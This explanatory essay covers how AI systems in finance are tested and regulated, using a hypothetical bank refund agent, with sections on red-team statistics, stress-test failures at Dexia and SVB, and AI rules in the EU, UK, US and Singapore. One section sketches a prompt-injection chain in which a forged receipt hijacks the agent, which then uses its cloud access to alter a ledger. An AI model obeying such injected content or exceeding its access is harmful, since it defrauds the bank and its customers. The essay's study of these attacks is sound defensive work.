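A random sample shows how the bank handles ordinary claims, which are not the kind a thief sends. Suppose one receipt in 100,000 has a layout that makes the agent pay without a purchase. A sample of 300 claims has a 0.3% chance of including one. Once a thief discovers this layout, he can use it every time, so the failure rate for his claims is 100%.

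Li and colleagues can correct for differences between test cases and real ones if the testers know what those differences are. But nobody knows how real attacks will differ from the tests if a thief changes his method each time it stops working. Li and colleagues explain that if the failure rate could change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, past trials would be no help in predicting the next one.

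A new model causes a similar problem. If the supplier replaces the model, the bank has 300 clean trials of the old version and none of the new one. It can rerun the agent on saved claims in minutes, but the approver would need a day and a half to review 300. The bank should decide in advance which changes make a result invalid, such as a new model, a new supplier or a higher payment limit. Small changes are harder to judge. Cloudflare's outage began with a change to database permissions, which few people would have considered a reason to retest a program that detects bots.

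### Estimating what two red teams missed

A red team's list of flaws doesn't show how many the team missed, but comparing the lists of two teams that worked independently can give a rough estimate. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws in the refund process, the second finds 15, and six are on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's 15, or 40%. If it found 40% of all the flaws, there are 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50 in total. The teams know of 20 + 15 − 6 = 29, so about 21 are still undiscovered.

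*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a way to estimate how many flaws in a piece of software are still undiscovered. One team reviews the code but does not fix the flaws it finds. A second team then reviews the same code, and the number of flaws it finds again gives an estimate of how many neither team has seen. Ecologists count animals in the same way, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate is less useful when developers change the code quickly, because they may add flaws faster than anyone fixes them.

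The estimate is usually too low because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose five of the six shared flaws were obvious enough for any team to find. The teams then found 15 and 10 of the harder flaws, with one in common, so the estimate for hard flaws is 15 × 10 ÷ 1 = 150. Adding the five obvious flaws gives a total of 155 from the same two lists, instead of 50.

Red teams do tend to find the same easy flaws. *STAR* (2024), which proposes a way to spread red teams' attacks more evenly, notes that teams gravitate towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses. But if one team attacks only the mailbox and the other only the help desk, they will share few flaws and the estimate will be too high. Chance also matters a lot with such small numbers. For example, four shared flaws would have given an estimated total of 75.

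### Dexia passed and needed rescue within months

In July 2011, the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European Banking Authority's stress test. Its core capital was 12.1% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2010 and fell to 10.4% in the adverse scenario, more than twice the 5% benchmark (Dexia, 2011). FIRSTonline's *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test* reports that only eight banks did better. The authority wanted banks below the benchmark to present plans by 15 October for restoring their capital (EBA, 2011). Dexia, which did not have to present a plan, needed a rescue before that date, and Belgium agreed to pay €4bn for its Belgian arm.

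The scenario did not include a default by a euro-area government. This was an obvious danger to include, because Greece, Ireland and Portugal had already needed rescues by July. The European Commission defended the test by pointing out that government debt markets had worsened since then, as Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011) reports. That is a fair reply to a charge of miscalculation, but it does not justify leaving out a default.

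The test also measured capital, but Dexia's immediate problem was that it relied heavily on short-term borrowing and lenders were pulling back. The National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* explains that the test kept each bank's balance sheet fixed as of December 2010. That assumption left out the possibility that lenders would stop lending.

### Silicon Valley Bank never took the main test

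Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served American technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. It had never taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure lists the requirements that applied.

| Test | When it applied to SVB |
|---|---|
| Annual stress test run by the bank itself | 2014 to 2018, until Congress relaxed the rules |
| Capital plan, with the bank's own projections under stress | First plan due in April 2022 |
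| Internal test of whether it had enough cash | Quarterly, from the third quarter of 2022 |
| Stress test run by the Federal Reserve | First due in 2024, or in 2020 under the earlier rules |

SVB might well have passed the Federal Reserve's test in 2022. The main scenario in the Federal Reserve's *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022) was a recession in which unemployment reached 10%, short-term interest rates stayed near zero and the ten-year government bond yield fell to 0.75%. Falling rates make existing bonds more valuable, but SVB lost money on its bonds because rates rose. A separate shock included rising government bond yields, but it applied only to banks with large trading operations. The American Bankers Association's *2022 stress test results and emerging headwinds* (2022) noted that some real financial conditions were already tighter than in the scenario, where mortgage rates peaked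 at 3.8%.

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, blamed this partly on the Fed's own rules. In *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing*, Barr (2023) explained that the scenario had to include unemployment of at least 10%, which usually comes with falling interest rates. He wanted extra scenarios to explore other dangers without affecting how much capital banks must hold.

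SVB's internal cash tests revealed the danger. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* describes a 30-day shortfall of about $18bn at the end of August 2022 and a 90-day shortfall of about $23bn a month later. In October, the bank changed its assumptions, which cut its estimated 30-day cash need by about $13bn. Supervisors had continued to rate its cash position as adequate. On 9 March, customers withdrew more than $40bn, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100bn the next day, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*.

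Whether SVB would have passed also depended on the pass mark. One standard test compares a bank's easily sold assets with the cash it might lose in 30 days. At the end of February 2023, ten days before it collapsed, SVB had 102.5% of what a reduced version of the rule would have required, but only 82.6% of what the full version would have. Neither version applied to it yet.

### Tests that firms learn to pass

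Firms can also prepare for a test without becoming safer. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) describes banks that bought cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But the banks would have had to keep renewing them, at prices that would have become prohibitive as a real recession approached. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

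On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to seek public comment on its stress-test scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr, who cast the only vote against, had compared full disclosure to handing out the questions in advance. Banking groups, which had sued over the old system's secrecy, argue that openness makes the test more accurate and helps banks plan. A Chinese news report, 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, includes both arguments and adds that all the large banks had passed again earlier in the year. The banks may all be strong, but a test that every bank passes does little to show which is weakest.

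For an AI system, testers can avoid much of this conflict by publishing the rules and keeping the test cases secret. The refund agent's developers need to know that the agent must never pay a refund without a matching purchase, but they don't need to see the forged receipts used in the test. If they saw them, they could train the agent to reject just those receipts.

Keeping the results secret is harder to justify. In 2009, when markets doubted all the large American banks, the government published each bank's result and told ten of the 19 to raise a total of $75bn. Confidence recovered, although Barr notes that the promise of public money also helped. An AI developer has a better reason to withhold the exact wording of a successful attack, but it can still publish how many attacks succeeded and which risks nobody tested.

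### Is red teaming "security theater"?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six early exercises on systems such as GPT-4 and Bing Chat, along with 104 research papers. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Specific examples were published for only half of the exercises, and outsiders often could not tell whether the developers had dealt with the problems. Some testers with limited time kept attacking the same weakness because it was easy.

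The researchers concluded that offering vaguely defined red teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater". But they also found that in all six cases it had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss. No release was stopped, but this is weaker evidence of theatre than it seems, because the developers may have fixed the worst problems first. A better sign would be if a company could not name any result that would have made it delay a release.

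Later work answers parts of the criticism. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about red teaming and responds with real cases from complete products. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when an attack success rate can count as a measurement of safety. These papers make good red teaming easier to recognise, but they don't require anyone to do it.

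### What a test report should contain

Feffer and colleagues found no standard for reporting red-team results, so they proposed a list of questions for testers to answer before, during and after an exercise. The table adapts their list to the refund agent and adds what the statistical examples require. The entries are invented.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| What the testers tested | Version 4.2 of the agent, with its filters, a £500 limit, the usual approvers and a copy of the ledger |
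| What counted as failure, and the acceptable rate, both set beforehand | A payment without a matching purchase, in at most 1 in 1,000 ordinary claims |
| How they chose the cases and when they stopped | 3,000 random claims from April, a number fixed in advance, then ten days of attacks |
| Who attacked, and with what help | Two outside teams that did not share notes, each with one employee's password |
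| All the results | No failures in the random claims; 20 and 15 flaws found by the teams, six of them shared |
| What they left out | Failure of the cloud company, and claims made by phone |
| Repairs | 26 flaws fixed and attacked again, three still open, with the head of refunds responsible |
| What the bank decided | To delay the launch until it had fixed the last three |
| When the result expires | After six months, or as soon as the model, the supplier or the limit changes |

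Based on this report, we can be 95% confident that version 4.2 wrongly pays fewer than 1 in 1,000 claims like April's, but a determined thief probably still has 20 or more ways to cheat it that neither team found.

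## Who can require these tests, and who gets access?

In one complete attack on the refund agent, a forged receipt hijacks the model, the agent uses its cloud account to reach another program, and that program changes the ledger. No single party can authorise a red team to try the whole attack. The bank can authorise attacks on its own mailbox, staff and ledger, but the model belongs to a developer whose terms may forbid attempts to make it misbehave, and the servers belong to a cloud company with thousands of other customers. The regulator can ask the bank for a test, but it can't consent on the developer's behalf.

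The bank can negotiate some of the missing permissions. The Bank of England (2024) notes in a supervisory statement that some large suppliers let customers test their own applications and data on the supplier's systems. This would cover the agent's settings but not the cloud company's own infrastructure. Under DORA, a supplier can also arrange one pooled penetration test for several financial firms. A small bank has little bargaining power, however, so it depends more on what the law or a voluntary scheme already opens to testing.

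| Rule or scheme | Binding? | Level it reaches | Would it cover the refund agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | Model | Only the model inside it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | Product, and some of the institution's oversight | Probably not |
| UK critical third parties | Yes | Institution (the supplier) | Only the cloud company |
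| US accord | No | Institution (the developer) and its models | Only the developer |
| Singapore pilot | No | Product | Yes, if the bank volunteered |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce any risks that could spread across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

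These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and restrict it or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets developers show that they comply. Signatories test for four main dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. None of these covers an agent that wrongly refuses refunds to people with poor English. Signatories should give the model tools like those it will have in use, which makes the test a little closer to a real product. They also need outside evaluators, unless the model is as safe as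 one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified.

Separate duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess credit or eligibility for welfare. The provider must test the system against measures chosen in advance. The organisation that deploys it must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. Public bodies and some private deployers must also assess the system's effects on people's rights. The Act does not require the deployer to hire a red team.

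These duties were due in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Amsterdam's welfare system would probably have counted as high-risk, but the refund agent probably would not, because the list covers credit scoring but not refunds. A British bank falls under the Act only if it uses the agent's decisions in the EU.

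### Britain's critical third parties

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its financial regulators can oversee suppliers whose failure could disrupt many firms at once. The Treasury decides which suppliers count as critical third parties. The first four, from 13 July 2026, were the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Treasury added five more in November, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine.

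A critical supplier must regularly test whether it could keep disruption to each important service at a tolerable level. The Bank of England expects these tests at least once a year. The supplier has to assume that something has already gone wrong, so it can't pass by arguing that a failure is unlikely. It should repeat a scenario with complications, such as a public holiday or a major software update. The regulators can also ask for their own scenarios.

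The FCA's *CTPS 5 Assurance, scenario testing and incident management playbook exercise* (2025) also requires each supplier to rehearse its incident plan with a representative sample of its customers. The first rehearsal is due within 12 months of designation, and later ones must follow at least every two years. For the four cloud companies, the first deadline is July 2027. The Bank of England points out that suppliers tend to hold such exercises internally, without feedback from the firms an incident would harm. A joint exercise could reveal conflicts between those firms' backup plans.

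The exercise's weak point is attendance, because customers do not have to take part. The Bank of England considers it in their interest to do so and says the exercise needs a critical mass of them. A bank that uses several critical suppliers might be invited to several exercises in one year and send junior staff to most of them.

The regulators do not treat a certificate as a substitute for these tests. A certificate may show that a supplier has a disaster recovery plan and tests it regularly, but not how demanding those tests were or whether the supplier could handle a particular crisis.

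### The call for AI stress tests

Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted the regulators to go further, and in January 2026 it called for AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that automated systems might cause. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said "I do not feel confident that our financial system is prepared" for a major AI incident (Insurance Journal, *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say*, 2026). The committee can make recommendations but cannot impose legal obligations, as the law firm HFW notes.

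In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), the Bank agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable but did not promise a separate AI stress test. Instead, it was analysing AI scenarios itself and working to include them in its existing cyber and operational tests. An industry taskforce it supports had published two scenarios in which attackers use AI, and an agreed way of dividing security work between AI suppliers and financial firms. The Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first designations in 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

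Adding AI to existing tests is reasonable, because a bank whose payments stop has to restore them whatever the cause. The absence of AI developers is a bigger gap. Breeden explained that an AI supplier could qualify for designation if the failure of its service threatened financial stability, and the Treasury may not yet have evidence that any supplier meets that condition. If the Treasury did designate one, the rules could cover more than outages, because they define disruption to include a service "not performing as intended". That could describe a model that stays online but gives bad answers.

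Supervisors can also question banks directly. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that US regulators have been asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. Regulators can do this quickly, but the reliability of the answers depends on the banks' own testing.

### The American accord

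On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The commitments are voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." They include internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight.

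The companies have since agreed to hire their outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They will choose the auditors before settling the standards those auditors will use. This may not matter if the auditors can insist on more demanding tests. But if their job is only to confirm that certain controls exist, the audits will have the same limits as the certificates that British regulators distrust.

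Newsday (2026) reports that an earlier US order, from June, lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. That order is also voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Neither arrangement includes a test of the refund agent, though a good audit might give the bank some confidence in the model's developer.

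### Singapore tested the applications

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched the pilot in February 2025 and published the results that May. Changi General Hospital, for example, submitted a tool that summarised medical reports. The testers examined the applications in their intended settings instead of scoring the underlying models.

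Deciding what to test was difficult because the important risks depended on how the system was used. A general benchmark could not show what counts as a dangerous omission from a medical summary, so testers needed time with people who knew the work. Suitable test data rarely existed, even at organisations with plenty of records, and participants often had to create it.

Testing only the final answer was sometimes not enough either. An application may retrieve a document, summarise it and then draw a conclusion, and a tester who sees only the conclusion can't tell which step failed. An outside tester of the refund agent therefore needs its logs as well as its decisions. Many testers used language models to grade the answers because people were too slow and expensive, but these graders needed careful instructions and checks by people.

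The pilot showed that outsiders can test a product if the deployer invites them in, but it could not show what reluctant organisations would have revealed. The organisers were also reporting on their own project. The pilot mainly tested applications, so it did not show how an organisation would cope if its staff, suppliers and customers all came under strain at once.

### Researchers without an invitation

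Outsiders who test a product uninvited risk losing their accounts or being sued. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts for such research. Researchers need the second promise because a misuse filter may not distinguish their tests from real misuse.

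Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing private data. Developers should not normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. However, developers set the criteria for admitting these evaluators, so the Code may not protect an outsider who finds a flaw by accident.

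A promise by the model's developer also covers only the developer's part of the system. A researcher who gets the refund agent to reveal another customer's records may still have broken the bank's terms or the law. The bank and the cloud company would have to make matching promises to protect tests of the whole deployment. A company might reasonably object that a thief, once caught, could claim to be a researcher. Requiring researchers to stop at the first private record and report it promptly would weaken that excuse.

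### What public events can add

Public red-teaming events let outsiders test a system chosen by the organisers, usually for a few days. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three events, finds that the public can evaluate systems only after companies have built them. A participant can show that the refund agent mishandles claims in Welsh, but can't question whether the bank should have dismissed its Welsh-speaking clerks.

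The interviewees also disagreed about who is qualified to run these tests. One complained that companies recruit "people you pick off the street" without basic training in testing. Others wanted doctors, or people from the groups a model might offend, because they recognise failures that engineers overlook. Both views are reasonable because finding a way into the ledger takes technical skill, while recognising that a refusal letter is insulting may take knowledge of the customer's language.

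Timing is another problem. Many practitioners preferred to test before release, but public events are easier to organise afterwards. One auditor interviewed for the study wanted a second stage after release to do research with real users, because they behave differently from red-teamers.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, which describes the public exercise held with NIST's ARIA pilot, also covers a late-2024 event where Singapore's IMDA and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. The organisers report that the event produced data for new benchmarks, which a small team of English-speaking engineers could not easily have supplied.

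### The people who do the attacking

Much red-team work is repetitive, and some of it is distressing. The refund agent's testers would mostly forge receipts, but people testing a general chatbot may spend days trying to make it describe child abuse or encourage suicide. *AI Red-Teaming is a Sociotechnical System. Now What?* (Gillespie et al., 2024) compares this work with content moderation, in which companies hired contractors to look at disturbing posts and were slow to deal with the psychological harm. A red-teamer may also have to imagine the abuse and write it, which a moderator does not have to do.

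The paper argues for research and does not measure how many red-teamers suffer harm. Its comparison still suggests sensible precautions, such as limits on daily exposure, access to counselling and the right to refuse a topic without losing pay.

Employment terms can also affect the findings. An academic interviewed for *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* enjoyed contract work for several companies, but said she did not depend on it. The work was temporary and had no benefits. A contractor who needs the next job may hesitate to report that a product should not launch, and one who leaves after two weeks will not be there to check the fix.

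### Who should see the results?

A detailed report on the refund agent would show people how to steal from the bank. Keeping it secret protects customers until the bank has fixed the flaws. Secrecy may also make the findings more accurate, since staff will admit more to a regulator than to a newspaper. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so a published attack may keep working against other agents for months.

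The case for publishing test reports is that secrecy also protects people who tested badly. If only the bank sees the report, three other banks using the same agent may lose money to the same forged receipt. Customers can't tell a demanding test from a token one, and researchers can't check the method. In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the White House framework for reviewing advanced models before their release. It objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access.

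Different readers can receive different amounts of detail. In Britain, critical suppliers to financial firms must give regulators their full annual self-assessment, and must give the firms a redacted copy along with the results of the required tests. The Bank of England wants "transparency by default" towards those firms and warns suppliers against an excessive "good news culture". The rules do not entitle the firms' customers to the same information.
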